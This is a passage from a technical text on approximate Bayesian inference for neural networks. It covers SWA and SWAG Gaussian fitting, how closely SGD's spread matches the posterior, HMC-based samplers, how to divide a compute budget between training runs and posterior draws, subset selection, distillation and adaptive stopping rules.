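The difference is much smaller when the weights vary little. If the standard deviation of w is 0.1 instead of 1, the mean prediction is 0.981, only about 0.001 below the prediction at the mean weight. Predictions from individual draws typically differ from the prediction at the mean weight by about 0.007. Izmailov and colleagues show why this holds more generally. Let Δ_i be the deviation of snapshot i from the mean weights. To first order, each prediction changes in proportion to Δ_i, and these changes cancel in the average because the deviations sum to zero. The average prediction therefore differs from the prediction at the mean weights only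 by terms of second order in the deviations.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a 164-layer network. Consecutive snapshots chose the same class for at most 87.3% of the test images, while the SWA network and the ensemble of snapshots agreed on 95.3%. A single averaged network can therefore approximate an ensemble of nearby networks fairly well. But these networks were deliberately kept close together, so the result doesn't show how well SWA approximates the posterior. The HMC samples described earlier disagree far more on some images, and a single network can represent that disagreement only by spreading its predicted probability across classes.

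### Fitting the Gaussian

SWAG follows the same path as SWA but also records how the weights vary. For each weight j it keeps a running mean of the square, which gives the variance

v_j = mean(w_j²) − (mean w_j)²

It also stores the last K deviations, d_1 to d_K. Each is the difference between a snapshot and the running mean at that moment. Together these give a Gaussian whose mean is the SWA solution w̄ and whose covariance is

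½ [diag(v) + (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k d_k d_kᵀ]

The first term treats the weights as independent. The second, called the low-rank term, records which weights moved together. Both terms include an estimate of each weight's variance, so Maddox and colleagues halve the sum to avoid counting the variance twice.

Nobody needs to build the full covariance matrix, which for a network with 11.2 million weights would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. To draw a network, SWAG uses

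w = w̄ + (1/√2) √v ⊙ z + (1/√(2(K − 1))) Σ_k u_k d_k

Here z contains one standard Gaussian draw for each weight, u_k is a standard Gaussian draw for the k-th stored deviation, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication.

A network with two weights shows what the fit does to the snapshots. Suppose the path gave (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2). The mean is (1.0, 2.0), and each weight has a v of 0.0267. For simplicity, take the deviations from this final mean: (0, 0), (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2). With K = 3, the low-rank term has a variance of 0.04 for each weight and a covariance of −0.04. Half the sum of the two terms is

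| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.0333 | −0.02 |
| Weight 2 | −0.02 | 0.0333 |

The two weights had a correlation of −1 in the snapshots, but their correlation in the fitted Gaussian is −0.02/0.0333 = −0.6. The original algorithm uses deviations from the running mean, which would give about −0.48. If z = (0.5, −1) and u = (0.3, 1.0, −0.5), the draw is (1.21, 1.73).

The two weights added up to 3 in every snapshot, but because their correlation is weaker in the Gaussian, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.16 across its draws. If the loss rises steeply when the sum changes, these draws will fit the data worse than any snapshot did. The standard deviation of the difference between the weights falls from 0.40 to 0.33, because the diagonal term shifts some variance from the direction in which SGD moved to one in which it never moved. With many snapshots, all of them stored,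 the two variance estimates agree and the fit halves every correlation.

### New networks without new training

SWAG is attractive for small ensembles because draws from its fitted Gaussian are independent, unlike neighbouring networks in an SGLD chain. The user can also draw more networks without resuming the training run.

Each draw still takes some computation if the network uses batch normalisation, because every new network needs its own statistics. Maddox and colleagues found that predictions were considerably worse when they skipped this step. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, they computed each network's statistics from a random tenth of the training data. Saving the networks along with their statistics avoids repeating this computation when the same networks are used again.

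SWAG stores K deviations, the mean and the mean square, which together take as much space as K + 2 copies of the weights. Maddox and colleagues used K = 20, which means 22 copies, or about a gigabyte for a ResNet-18. A user who only wants five networks can draw them, save them and discard the Gaussian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) avoids most of this storage by fitting SWAG to a small set of weights during fine-tuning. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares SWAG with a more compact approximation on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. SWAG had competitive accuracy but a worse log loss, and it stored 208 million numbers, compared with 1.5 million for the other method.

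Drawing more networks from the fitted Gaussian reduces sampling error but adds no information about the posterior, because the snapshots have already fixed the Gaussian. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, no stochastic-gradient sampler can produce more than one effectively independent sample per pass through the data. By that standard, a Gaussian fitted over 140 epochs contains the information of at most 140 independent samples, however many networks the user draws from it.

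All the draws also come from near one solution. Sampling from several basins requires several training runs, with a Gaussian fitted to each. The next section describes this method, called MultiSWAG.

### What sets the width of the Gaussian

Mandt and colleagues worked out when SGD's path would match the posterior. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same everywhere near the solution, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic. Under these assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum.

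For one direction in weight space, let a be the curvature of the mean loss, c the variance of one example's gradient, ℓ the learning rate, B the batch size and N the number of training examples. In the long run, the two variances are approximately

SGD: ℓc/(2Ba)    posterior: 1/(Na)

The ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior's is ℓNc/(2B). The curvature cancels, so if c is the same in every direction, SGD's distribution has the same shape as the posterior, and a learning rate of 2B/(Nc) also gives it the same width. If c varies, no single learning rate can match every direction, and Mandt and colleagues' best rate uses the average of c. Momentum doesn't help, because it multiplies the variance by the same factor in all directions. A full matrix of step sizes would make the match exact, but it would be as large as the covariance matrix that SWAG avoids building.

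In a neural network c is unlikely to be uniform. In the SGLD section, the curvature of the log posterior in well-determined directions was roughly N times the variance of one example's gradient, which means that c is about equal to a. SGD's variance is then ℓ/(2B) in all these directions, however strongly the data constrain them. In directions that only the prior constrains, every batch gives the same gradient, so there is no noise and SGD eventually stops spreading. For a learning rate of 0.05, a batch size of 128 and no momentum, this approximation gives:

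| Curvature of the log posterior | Standard deviation in the posterior | Standard deviation along SGD's path |
|---|---|---|
| 7,800 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 780 | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| 5 (prior only) | 0.447 | 0 |

SGD's path is slightly wider than the posterior in the first direction and less than half as wide in the second. It has no width in the third, where the posterior is widest.

Measurements on real networks are more encouraging in some directions. Maddox and colleagues plotted the loss of a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 along the directions in which SWAG had the most variance. The posterior was wider in directions where SWAG's variance was larger, and the contours of the two matched well. But these directions are very few compared with the network's millions of weights. The team expects SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction, because SGD moves very little along it. A later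 section compares SWAG's uncertainty with HMC's.

The same team checked Mandt and colleagues' assumptions and found that they do not hold for deep networks. At the end of training, the curvature of the loss ranged from −272 to 3,580, so the surface curved downwards in some directions rather than forming a bowl. The theory's optimal learning rate was around 4, but a usable rate is about 0.1. SGD's variance is proportional to the learning rate, so if the rest of the theory held, a rate of 0.1 would give about a fortieth of the variance that best matches the posterior. One assumption partly held, in that the total gradient noise was nearly constant during the phase in which SWAG collects snapshots, but the total does not show how the noise is divided among directions.

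SGD may not settle into a fixed distribution. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five image classifiers whose performance had levelled off. Over ten more epochs, the networks' distance from their starting weights kept growing and showed no sign of reaching a limit. Collecting SWAG snapshots for longer could therefore produce a wider Gaussian, even though the posterior is the same. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives two reasons why SGD's final distribution differs from the Bayesian posterior: the noise in SGD varies with direction and position, and a neural network's loss is flat in many directions.

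In practice, the learning rate is a setting to tune for good predictions. Maddox and colleagues recommend choosing it by log-likelihood on validation data. As with tuning the temperature, this may improve test scores while moving the predictions away from the true model average.

### How many draws, what rank and what scale

Maddox and colleagues varied the number of SWAG draws for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, with K = 20. About three draws were enough to match SWA's log loss, and about 30 gave a stable accuracy, roughly the same as SWA's. SWA is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only one or two networks per input. One or two SWAG draws lose the benefit of averaging the weights and are too few to gain much from averaging predictions.

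The rank K mattered less. The team fitted SWAG to a 56-layer network, using either the last 20 deviations or up to 140. In both cases, averages of 30 draws were about as accurate as SWA. The test measured only accuracy, so a higher rank might still bring the predicted probabilities closer to the posterior's.

They also multiplied the summed covariance by different constants. Values below 1 gave a better log loss, and 0.25 and 0.5 did best. This gives the factor of ½ in SWAG's formula some experimental support, in addition to the argument about double counting. Scaling a Gaussian's covariance by a constant changes its temperature by the same factor, so these results resemble those for cold posteriors, where a narrower distribution also predicted better. The experiment did not test whether the narrower distribution was closer to the posterior.

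SWAG can fail altogether when there is little training data. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* scored small regression networks on artificial data with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the observed value (lower is better). With 30 training examples, SWAG scored 1.40, even after excluding the runs that failed to converge, while a deep ensemble scored 0.22. With 500 examples, SWAG scored 0.175 and the ensemble 0.170.

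### SWA, SWAG and SGLD in the 2019 experiments

Maddox and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with three networks. SWAG averaged 30 draws per prediction. The table gives the log loss.

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.731 | 0.947 | 0.796 |
| SWA | 1.278 | 0.737 | 0.668 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1.039 | 0.677 | 0.613 |
| SWAG, diagonal term only | 1.016 | 0.684 | 0.615 |
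| SWAG | 0.948 | 0.660 | 0.608 |
| SGLD | 0.970 | 0.698 | 0.678 |
| Averaged predictions of the snapshots | 0.898 | 0.784 | 0.766 |

SWAG's confidence was better calibrated than SWA's, but its predictions were not more accurate. On the Wide ResNet, SWA was 82.4% accurate and SWAG 82.2%. Temperature scaling achieves much of the same gain in calibration with a single network. It divides the network's final scores by one number chosen on validation data and, despite its name, does not change the posterior. For inputs similar to the training data, SWA with temperature scaling is a strong alternative to SWAG and needs a thirtieth of the forward passes.

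SWAG also did not always improve on SWA's log loss. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet had a log loss of 0.108 with SWA and 0.112 with SWAG. On ImageNet, however, SWAG lowered the log loss of a 152-layer network from 0.868 to 0.821.

SGLD diverged unless the team multiplied its noise by 0.0005, so they were in effect sampling a very cold posterior. SWAG predicted better than this tuned version of SGLD on most of the networks, but the comparison does not show which method is closer to the posterior at T = 1.

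In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) classified the sleep stages of mice with two kinds of network and found smaller differences between the methods on ordinary test data. SWA, SWAG and SGLD had log losses of 0.141, 0.138 and 0.152 with one network and 0.135, 0.137 and 0.143 with the other. The differences between SWA and SWAG are well within the uncertainty over training runs. On recordings from other laboratories, genotypes and species, SWAG did better than SWA on every averaged measure, which suggests that the spread of its draws is more useful when the data differ from the training data.

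### Fitting a Gaussian to HMC samples

SWAG can have method error for two reasons. SGD's path may have the wrong centre and width, and a Gaussian may be the wrong shape for the posterior. Fitting Gaussians to HMC samples instead removes only the first source of error.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, did this for small networks that separate two interlocking crescents of points. They kept each network at about 1,000 weights while varying the number of hidden layers from one to ten, and drew 1,000 samples with NUTS, the self-tuning version of HMC. The distributions of individual weights often had several peaks, and a single Gaussian fitted to all the samples would have been centred between them. So they fitted a mixture of up to four Gaussians, kept only the dominant one, and measured how much worse the fit became when they dropped the correlations between weights. The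 fit became much worse in shallow networks but almost no worse in deeper ones.

This suggests that SWAG's diagonal term may be nearly sufficient in a deep network. Farquhar and colleagues found no visible difference in log loss between diagonal and full SWAG on CIFAR-100 for networks of 2 to 38 layers. But in the 2019 results, full SWAG did better on all three CIFAR-100 networks, by as much as 0.07 for VGG-16, so correlations along SGD's path can evidently still matter in some deep networks.

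The HMC experiment compares one Gaussian with another, so it doesn't measure how well either fits the posterior. By design, it covers only one peak, and a thousand samples are few for estimating a full covariance matrix with half a million distinct entries.

Xiao and colleagues tested more directly whether a Gaussian can replace the HMC samples when making predictions. They drew 1,000 HMC samples for their digit classifier, computed the mean and variance of each weight, and averaged the predictions of networks drawn from the resulting diagonal Gaussian. They repeated this after reordering the hidden units of every sample to match one reference sample, and did the same with their five separately trained networks. The table compares each set of predictions with the original HMC average.

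| Gaussian fitted to | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| HMC samples as drawn | 12% | 0.864 |
| HMC samples after reordering | 82% | 0.657 |
| Five trained networks, as trained | 52% | 0.721 |
| Five trained networks after reordering | 98.7% | 0.050 |

Without reordering, the summary of the HMC samples had an agreement hardly better than guessing among ten digits. Reordering fixed most of the class choices but left a very large total variation distance of 0.657. Because HMC is confident about most of these images, this distance means that the Gaussian typically gave the right digit only about a third of the probability. Xiao and colleagues suspect that their matching algorithm works less well between networks with different losses, as HMC samples have. The diagonal form may also contribute, because it discards every correlation between weights. Farquhar and colleagues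 found that these correlations matter most in networks with only one hidden layer, like this one.

The Gaussian around the five reordered networks came much closer to HMC's predictions, although it describes the posterior over weights less accurately. It is narrower, so its draws stay near networks that fit the data well. SWAG benefits from the same effect on easy inputs. If a long HMC run is already available, keeping a few of its samples is safer than replacing them with a diagonal Gaussian.

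## Choosing which few networks to keep

HMC, SGLD and SWAG can all supply more networks than a user would want to run for each prediction. A user limited to ten forward passes per input could take all ten networks from one training run or chain, one from each of ten separate starts, or something in between. The best choice depends on how much networks from the same start differ, compared with networks from different starts.

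### The variance from starts and draws

Take the probability of one class on one input, as predicted by draw j from start m, and split it into three parts:

p_mj = μ + a_m + e_mj

Here μ is the average over unlimited starts and draws, a_m is the difference between start m's average and μ, and e_mj is the difference between a single draw and its start's average. B is the variance of a_m (between starts), and W is the variance of e_mj (within a start).

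Now average over M starts with n independent draws each. All n draws from a start share the same a_m, so extra draws do nothing to average it out, and it contributes B/M. The e_mj are all independent and contribute W/(Mn). The total is

variance = B/M + W/(Mn)

If the total number of networks, Mn, is fixed, the second term is the same for every split, and more starts always reduce the first term. The table uses B = 0.04 and W = 0.02.

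| Starts × draws | Networks to run | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 10 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 2 × 5 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 10 × 1 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| 1 × unlimited | unlimited | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| 2 × 1 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.17 |

In this example, two networks from separate starts are better than any number of networks from one start. Setting (B + W)/M equal to B gives M = 1 + W/B = 1.5, so unlimited draws from one start are as good as 1.5 single networks from separate starts.

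B and W depend on the sampler as well as the posterior, and they vary from input to input. A chain that travels further covers more of the variation that would otherwise appear between chains with different starting points, so B falls and W rises. For a chain, n is again the equivalent number of independent draws, not the number of saved networks.

### Training time and wrong proportions

The formula counts only networks, but a new start usually takes far more training than another draw from an existing one. Suppose each start takes c_s epochs of training and burn-in, and each independent draw takes another c_d. A budget of C epochs then pays for M = C/(c_s + n·c_d) starts, and the variance becomes

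(B + W/n)(c_s + n·c_d)/C

This is smallest at n = √(W·c_s/(B·c_d)). With the same B and W, 200 epochs per start and 10 per draw, the best n is about 3. Training for 2,100 epochs allows either ten starts with one draw each or seven starts with ten draws each, and both have a variance of 0.006. Nine starts with three draws each take slightly less training and have a variance of 0.0052. The differences are small, and the three options need 10, 70 and 27 forward passes respectively, so the ten single draws are the obvious choice when prediction time is limited.

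The balance is different for HMC because every new chain must repeat the burn-in. With a burn-in of 50 iterations, ten samples from one chain take 60 iterations, while one sample from each of ten chains takes 510.

Training runs from separate starts can also reach basins in the wrong proportions. In the earlier example, 70% of the posterior gives a label a probability of 0.99 and 30% gives it 0.01, so the true model average is 0.696. If training runs ended in each group equally often, the average over unlimited runs would be 0.50. The squared method error would then be 0.038 and the sampling variance from M runs would be 0.24/M, so the method error would be larger with seven or more runs. Nobody knows the actual proportions for a large network, so it is hard to say how often this matters.

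Finally, a deep ensemble keeps the trained network from each start, which lies near a peak of the posterior, rather than a random draw. This removes most of the W term, but it replaces the average over the basin with a prediction made at the peak, and the previous section's one-weight example showed how much the two can differ. An ensemble of trained networks can therefore have less sampling error than an equally large set of posterior samples but more method error.

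### How much separate starts are worth

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) introduced MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, which combine separate starts with the weight averaging of the previous section. MultiSWA trains several networks from different random starts, averages the weights along each training path, and then averages the resulting networks' predictions. MultiSWAG fits a Gaussian around each solution and averages the predictions of networks drawn from all the Gaussians. This approximates the posterior by an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians, one per training run.

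Neither method needs much more training than a deep ensemble with the same number of runs. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, Wilson and Izmailov found that both had a better log-likelihood than deep ensembles when the number of runs was small. With heavy blurring, MultiSWAG's log-likelihood was still better even with many runs. But it ran more networks per input, because it drew several from each Gaussian.

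With only ten forward passes, MultiSWA is probably better than MultiSWAG. Maddox and colleagues needed about three draws from a SWAG Gaussian to match the log loss of its mean, so ten passes would allow about three starts under MultiSWAG but ten under MultiSWA. MultiSWAG would therefore give up most of the reduction in B/M for draws that only about match the log loss of each start's mean.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) compares many methods by their deep ensemble equivalent, the number of separately trained networks whose averaged predictions would perform as well as the method. Most of the popular techniques averaged dozens of networks per prediction but performed only as well as a few separately trained ones. Co-author Dmitry Vetrov had helped develop SWAG, one of the methods compared, so the result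 is unlikely to reflect a bias against such methods.

The variance formula predicts this when B is large compared with W. If thorough sampling around one start does as well as three separate networks, then W is about 2B, provided sampling error explains the whole difference. In practice the score also reflects method error, so it gives only a rough estimate of W/B.

The team measured performance by log-likelihood after temperature scaling. They chose the scaling factor on one half of the test set, scored the other half, and repeated this over five random splits. They found that the ranking of methods by log-likelihood can be arbitrary without temperature scaling, because much of the difference comes from overconfidence that scaling would remove. After scaling, ordinary networks matched variational inference and dropout in most cases on several architectures.

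They also found that test-time augmentation is a strong alternative to keeping several networks, given the same number of forward passes. It runs one network on several randomly altered copies of the input and averages the predictions, with no extra training or storage. It improved deep ensembles too, although on ImageNet only after temperature scaling. If the goal is good predictions, it is worth trying before training more networks. It does not bring predictions closer to the long-run HMC reference, because HMC averages over weights for the original image.

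With HMC, Izmailov and colleagues gained little from splitting the same computation across two or three chains, but their chains travelled much further than an ordinary training run does after it settles. For the 91% of CIFAR-10 probabilities with an R-hat below 1.1, the variance between chain means (B) is at most about 8% of the variance within a chain (W). If W = 0.02 and B = 0.0016, the average of ten independent draws has a variance of 0.0036 when they all come from one chain and 0.0022 when each comes from a different chain. The extra starts still help, but far less than in the first example, and each needs its own burn-in.

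### Sampling from trained starting points

A Bayesian deep ensemble tries to reduce both terms of the formula. It has three stages:

1. Train several networks from separate random starts, as for an ordinary deep ensemble.
2. Start a chain from each trained network and discard a warm-up period.
3. Keep samples from every chain and average all their predictions.

The 2024 study by Sommer and colleagues ran the chains with NUTS, the self-tuning version of HMC. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced NUTS with a sampler in which the weights move at constant speed. If f(w) is the log posterior, d the number of weights and u the direction of travel, the motion is

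dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ)[∇f(w)/(d − 1) dt + η dZ]

The gradient and random noise dZ of strength η change the direction of travel, u. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any push along u, so u keeps length 1. The method, MILE, skips the accept-or-reject test. Exact motion would keep a certain energy constant, so the sampler measures how much that energy varies from step to step and adjusts the step size to keep the variation small.

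MILE runs 50,000 warm-up steps per chain, then 10,000 sampling steps, and keeps every tenth or every hundredth sample. Each step needs two gradient evaluations, so a chain needs 120,000. NUTS needed about 1.1 million on the same kind of problem. On a protein regression task, training the 12 starting networks took 12 minutes. Sampling then took another 20 minutes with MILE, compared with 153 for NUTS, and MILE's log-likelihood was slightly better.

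Sommer and colleagues also scored single chains, which makes it possible to see where the improvement comes from. The table gives log-likelihoods.

| Task | One trained network | One chain | Deep ensemble | A chain from every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 |
| Digits, small network | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| Clothing, small network | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
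| Clothing, larger network | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| Film reviews, 55,778 weights | −0.591 | −0.583 | −0.562 | −0.481 |

On the ionosphere data, one chain gave almost all of the improvement, and starting more chains added nothing. For the small clothing classifier, one chain hardly improved on a single trained network, but separate starts helped a great deal. Nobody could have known in advance how best to divide the networks among chains for both tasks. Running two or three short chains and comparing their average predictions is a sensible way to decide.

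MILE's chains do not sample the posterior exactly. The team acknowledges that starting from trained networks biases the distribution, and a version of R-hat that compares parts of the same chain stayed well above 1.1. But the chains ran without numerical failures, whereas the unmodified sampler failed in 78% to 86% of chains.

### Larger networks

MILE requires gradients over the full data set. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to small batches as pSMILE. pSMILE adds no noise of its own because batch gradients are already noisy. But that noise is stronger for some weights than for others, which pulls the chain away from the posterior, so pSMILE rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its noise. It also undoes any step whose energy error is unusually large. Without this safeguard, the closely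 related SMILE fell to 10% accuracy in a test on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing.

The team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from eight starting points and kept 100 networks from each pSMILE chain. The table gives log-likelihoods for pSMILE and other samplers.

| Method | One start | Eight starts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network only | −0.439 | −0.303 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | −0.387 | −0.291 |
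| Cyclical SGLD | −0.365 | −0.258 |
| pSMILE | −0.355 | −0.260 |

Eight trained networks scored 0.05 better than 100 pSMILE samples from one start and needed less than a tenth of the forward passes. Sampling around all eight starts improved the score by another 0.04 but required 800 passes. The difference between cyclical SGLD and pSMILE was within the variation between repetitions, so the choice between these two samplers mattered much less than the number of starts.

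The order was the same for a small language model with 10.8 million weights. Its perplexity, the exponential of the mean negative log probability per character, was 5.04 for one trained network, 4.78 for one pSMILE chain, 4.45 for four trained networks, and 4.30 for chains from four starts.

Sommer and Rügamer report results from a 2025 study by Paulin and colleagues, which used a still larger image classifier with 73 million weights. The study's sampler, SMS-UBU, goes through the batches in order and then in reverse, so part of the batch error cancels. It reached a log loss of 0.31 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.56 for SWA. But SWA produces a single network, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from sampling and how much from averaging several networks.

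Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, tested how many chains are worth running. On tabular data and small image classifiers, the log-likelihood rose steeply at first and levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, though it kept creeping up as far as 10,000. They also gave deep ensembles the same running time. On a regression task about aerofoils, ten chains had a log-likelihood of 0.77 and a prediction error of 0.142. An ensemble of 125 networks had 0.03 and 0.287. (Log-likelihoods in regression can be positive because they use densities.)

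On the ionosphere data, a single chain scored higher (−0.154) than an ensemble of 8,000 trained networks (−0.292). The ensemble lacked variety within each basin, and more trained networks would not have closed the gap because sampling error is already negligible at that size.

On CIFAR-10, with a small network of 76,106 weights, the advantage was much smaller. Ten chains scored −0.515 and ten trained networks scored −0.534. Sampling increased the running time by about a quarter.

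### Whether the gain survives with ten networks

These results support sampling around trained networks when there is plenty of time for prediction. The image and tabular comparisons keep 100 to 1,000 networks per chain. In the aerofoil comparison by Kobialka and colleagues, the ten chains used 80 times as many networks per prediction as the ensemble of 125. In the aerofoil comparison by Sommer and Rügamer, the single chain that matched 35 ensemble members contained 1,000 samples. Neither result shows how well five or ten of those samples would predict.

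For squared prediction error, we can estimate the answer from published figures. If E₁ is the root-mean-square error of one random posterior sample and E∞ that of the full average, then the average of S independent samples has an expected squared error of

E∞² + (E₁² − E∞²)/S

The 2024 study by Sommer and colleagues gives both numbers for two regression tasks covered in the HMC section. The rows for 5, 10 and 20 samples are calculated from this formula.

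| Networks averaged | Error on concrete data | Error on aerofoil data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 posterior sample | 0.554 | 0.250 |
| 5 posterior samples | 0.339 | 0.197 |
| 10 posterior samples | 0.301 | 0.190 |
| 20 posterior samples | 0.280 | 0.186 |
| All posterior samples | 0.258 | 0.182 |
| 1 trained network | 0.317 | 0.252 |
| Deep ensemble of 12 | 0.282 | 0.239 |

On the aerofoil data, two posterior samples would beat the ensemble. On the concrete data, about seven would match one trained network and 19 would match the ensemble of 12. The calculation assumes that each sample comes from a separate chain. Samples from the same chain would reduce the error more slowly.

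So keeping only a few samples can erase the gain, depending on how poorly single samples fit. The concrete data may be the better guide for large image classifiers, because single HMC samples on CIFAR-10 were also worse than ordinarily trained networks. Someone who can keep only one network per start should compare a random sample with the trained network and the SWA solution on validation data. If the aim is to match the long-run reference, the comparison should instead use total variation distance from that reference.

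Most of this evidence also comes from people with a stake in the methods. Sommer and Rügamer co-wrote the MILE and pSMILE studies, the study by Kobialka and colleagues, and the paper that argues for wider use of sampling. Their code is public and they report unfavourable details, such as the strong results of cyclical SGLD. But they compare log-likelihoods without temperature scaling. On Imagenette, a collection of photographs, for example, pSMILE improved the log-likelihood of a 22-million-weight network from −0.986 to −0.771, while accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%. Temperature scaling might have given the deep ensemble much of that improvement without any more networks.

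### Thinning a long run

The simplest way to reduce a long run is to keep evenly spaced samples. How much information this loses depends on the correlation between neighbours. In a chain of 1,000 saved networks where the predictions of neighbouring networks have a correlation of 0.99, decaying steadily with distance, the average of all 1,000 is as precise as the average of 5.6 independent draws. Ten networks spaced 100 apart are equivalent to 5.1 independent draws, and ten consecutive networks to barely more than one.

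When a chain mixes slowly, keeping evenly spaced samples therefore loses very little information. If the samples are nearly independent, keeping 10 of 1,000 discards 99% of the information, but no other ten networks chosen without looking at their predictions would do better.

Sommer and Rügamer nevertheless advise against thinning as a default, because different uses may call for different subsets. Estimating the tails of a distribution, for instance, takes more samples than estimating its mean. In the MILE study, they and their colleagues thinned their chains by a factor of 10 or 100 and expected no notable loss of quality, because the samples were highly correlated. A user with enough disk space can reconcile the two positions by saving every sample, then choosing a small set for prediction.

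With several chains, the variance formula says to take one network from each before taking a second from any.

### Choosing and weighting a subset

A user who has saved a long run can also choose networks by their predictions. A greedy version works like this:

1. Run every saved network on a few thousand inputs, which need no labels, and store the predicted probabilities.
2. Average them to get the target.
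3. Pick the network whose predictions are closest to the target.
4. Add whichever network brings the average of the chosen set closest to the target, and repeat until the set is full.

In the earlier example with the 70% and 30% groups, this method can pick seven networks from one group and three from the other, which matches the target exactly. Ten random draws would typically miss it by 0.14. An exact match is impossible on thousands of images at once, because networks that agree on one image disagree on another. The chosen set will also match the full average more closely on the inputs used to select it than on new inputs, so its distance from that average has to be measured on inputs not used in the selection.

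Unequal weights can help further. In the same example, two networks with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.696, the exact average, whereas an equal mixture gives 0.50. One can find such weights by minimising the squared distance between the weighted predictions and the target, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

Weights can also correct for starts that reached basins in the wrong proportions, but only if the target has the right proportions. If the target is a set of chains with the wrong proportions, the fitted weights reproduce the error. Choosing weights to maximise the log-likelihood of held-out labels can, like tuning the temperature, improve test scores while moving the result away from the true model average.

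Sommer and Rügamer expect that weighting the networks and selecting them carefully will reduce prediction time and perhaps improve accuracy. They propose this as a research programme but do not test it. The released HMC samples would be good for testing it, because the target to approximate would be the long-run reference itself.

### Distilling the average into one network

Distillation trains a single new network, the student, to reproduce the averaged predictions. If q(k) is the average probability of class k and r(k) is the student's, the training loss for one input is

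−Σ_k q(k) log r(k)

This is the usual cross-entropy loss with the averaged probabilities in place of the correct label, and it is smallest when r equals q. The inputs need no labels, so the student can learn from more images than the original networks did. Once trained, the student needs only one forward pass per prediction.

A perfectly trained student would match the model average on every input, which no single posterior sample can do when the samples disagree. But because the student keeps only the average, a prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes doesn't show whether every network predicted 0.5 or half the networks put all their probability on one class and half on the other. The student also loses the correlations between predictions on different inputs, so it cannot give the joint probability that two images both belong to class A. A user who needs either kind of information has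 to keep several networks.

The student is also least reliable far from its training inputs, where it hasn't been trained to match the average prediction. Ashukha and colleagues left distillation out of their comparison to measure the ensembles themselves, so their scores don't show how much of an ensemble's benefit a student would keep.

### Deciding when to stop

Running the same number of networks on every input wastes computation on easy inputs. Running them one at a time and stopping when the average looks settled can reduce this waste, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if it is checked once. Someone who checks it after every draw and stops at the first convincing result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

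Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, solve this with a confidence sequence. After t draws, it gives a lower bound L_t(k) and an upper bound U_t(k) for the average probability of each class k. With a probability of at least 95%, all these intervals contain the true averages at every t simultaneously, so the user can check as often as they like. The stopping rule depends on the purpose:

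- To name the most likely class, stop when the leading class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound.
- To estimate all the probabilities to within ε, stop when no bound is further than ε from the current average.
- To decide whether any class reaches a probability of q, stop when some lower bound reaches q or all upper bounds are below it.

They tested the first rule on 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and a Laplace approximation that treats the weights as independent. The rule could use up to 200 draws and checked the bounds at eight points, starting at 16 draws. They compared its results with the most likely class in a separate average of 1,000 draws.

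| Draws per image | Agreement with the 1,000-draw average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.4% | 0.125 |
| 136 | 99.8% | 0.566 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0.813 |
| Adaptive, 48.6 on average | 99.8% | 0.253 |

Half the images needed no more than 24 draws, while a quarter needed at least 183. The rule reached a decision for 89.9% of the images, and all of those decisions agreed with the 1,000-draw average. The rest were too close to decide within 200 draws. Calculating the bounds took about a fifth of the adaptive method's time.

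For many uses, going from 98.4% to 99.8% would not justify doubling the computing time. On most images where 30 draws disagree, the leading classes are nearly tied, so choosing the other class barely changes the expected accuracy. The adaptive rule is more useful when a wrong choice has serious consequences and a person can examine the undecided cases.

The reference in this test is the Laplace approximation's own average, so the guarantee covers only sampling error. An approximation with a large method error can still pass with 100% agreement. The approximation was also very narrow. Denoodt and Hess used validation log loss to choose a prior precision of 300,000, which limits each weight's standard deviation to 0.0018. Networks drawn from a wider posterior would disagree more, so reaching the same agreement would take more draws.

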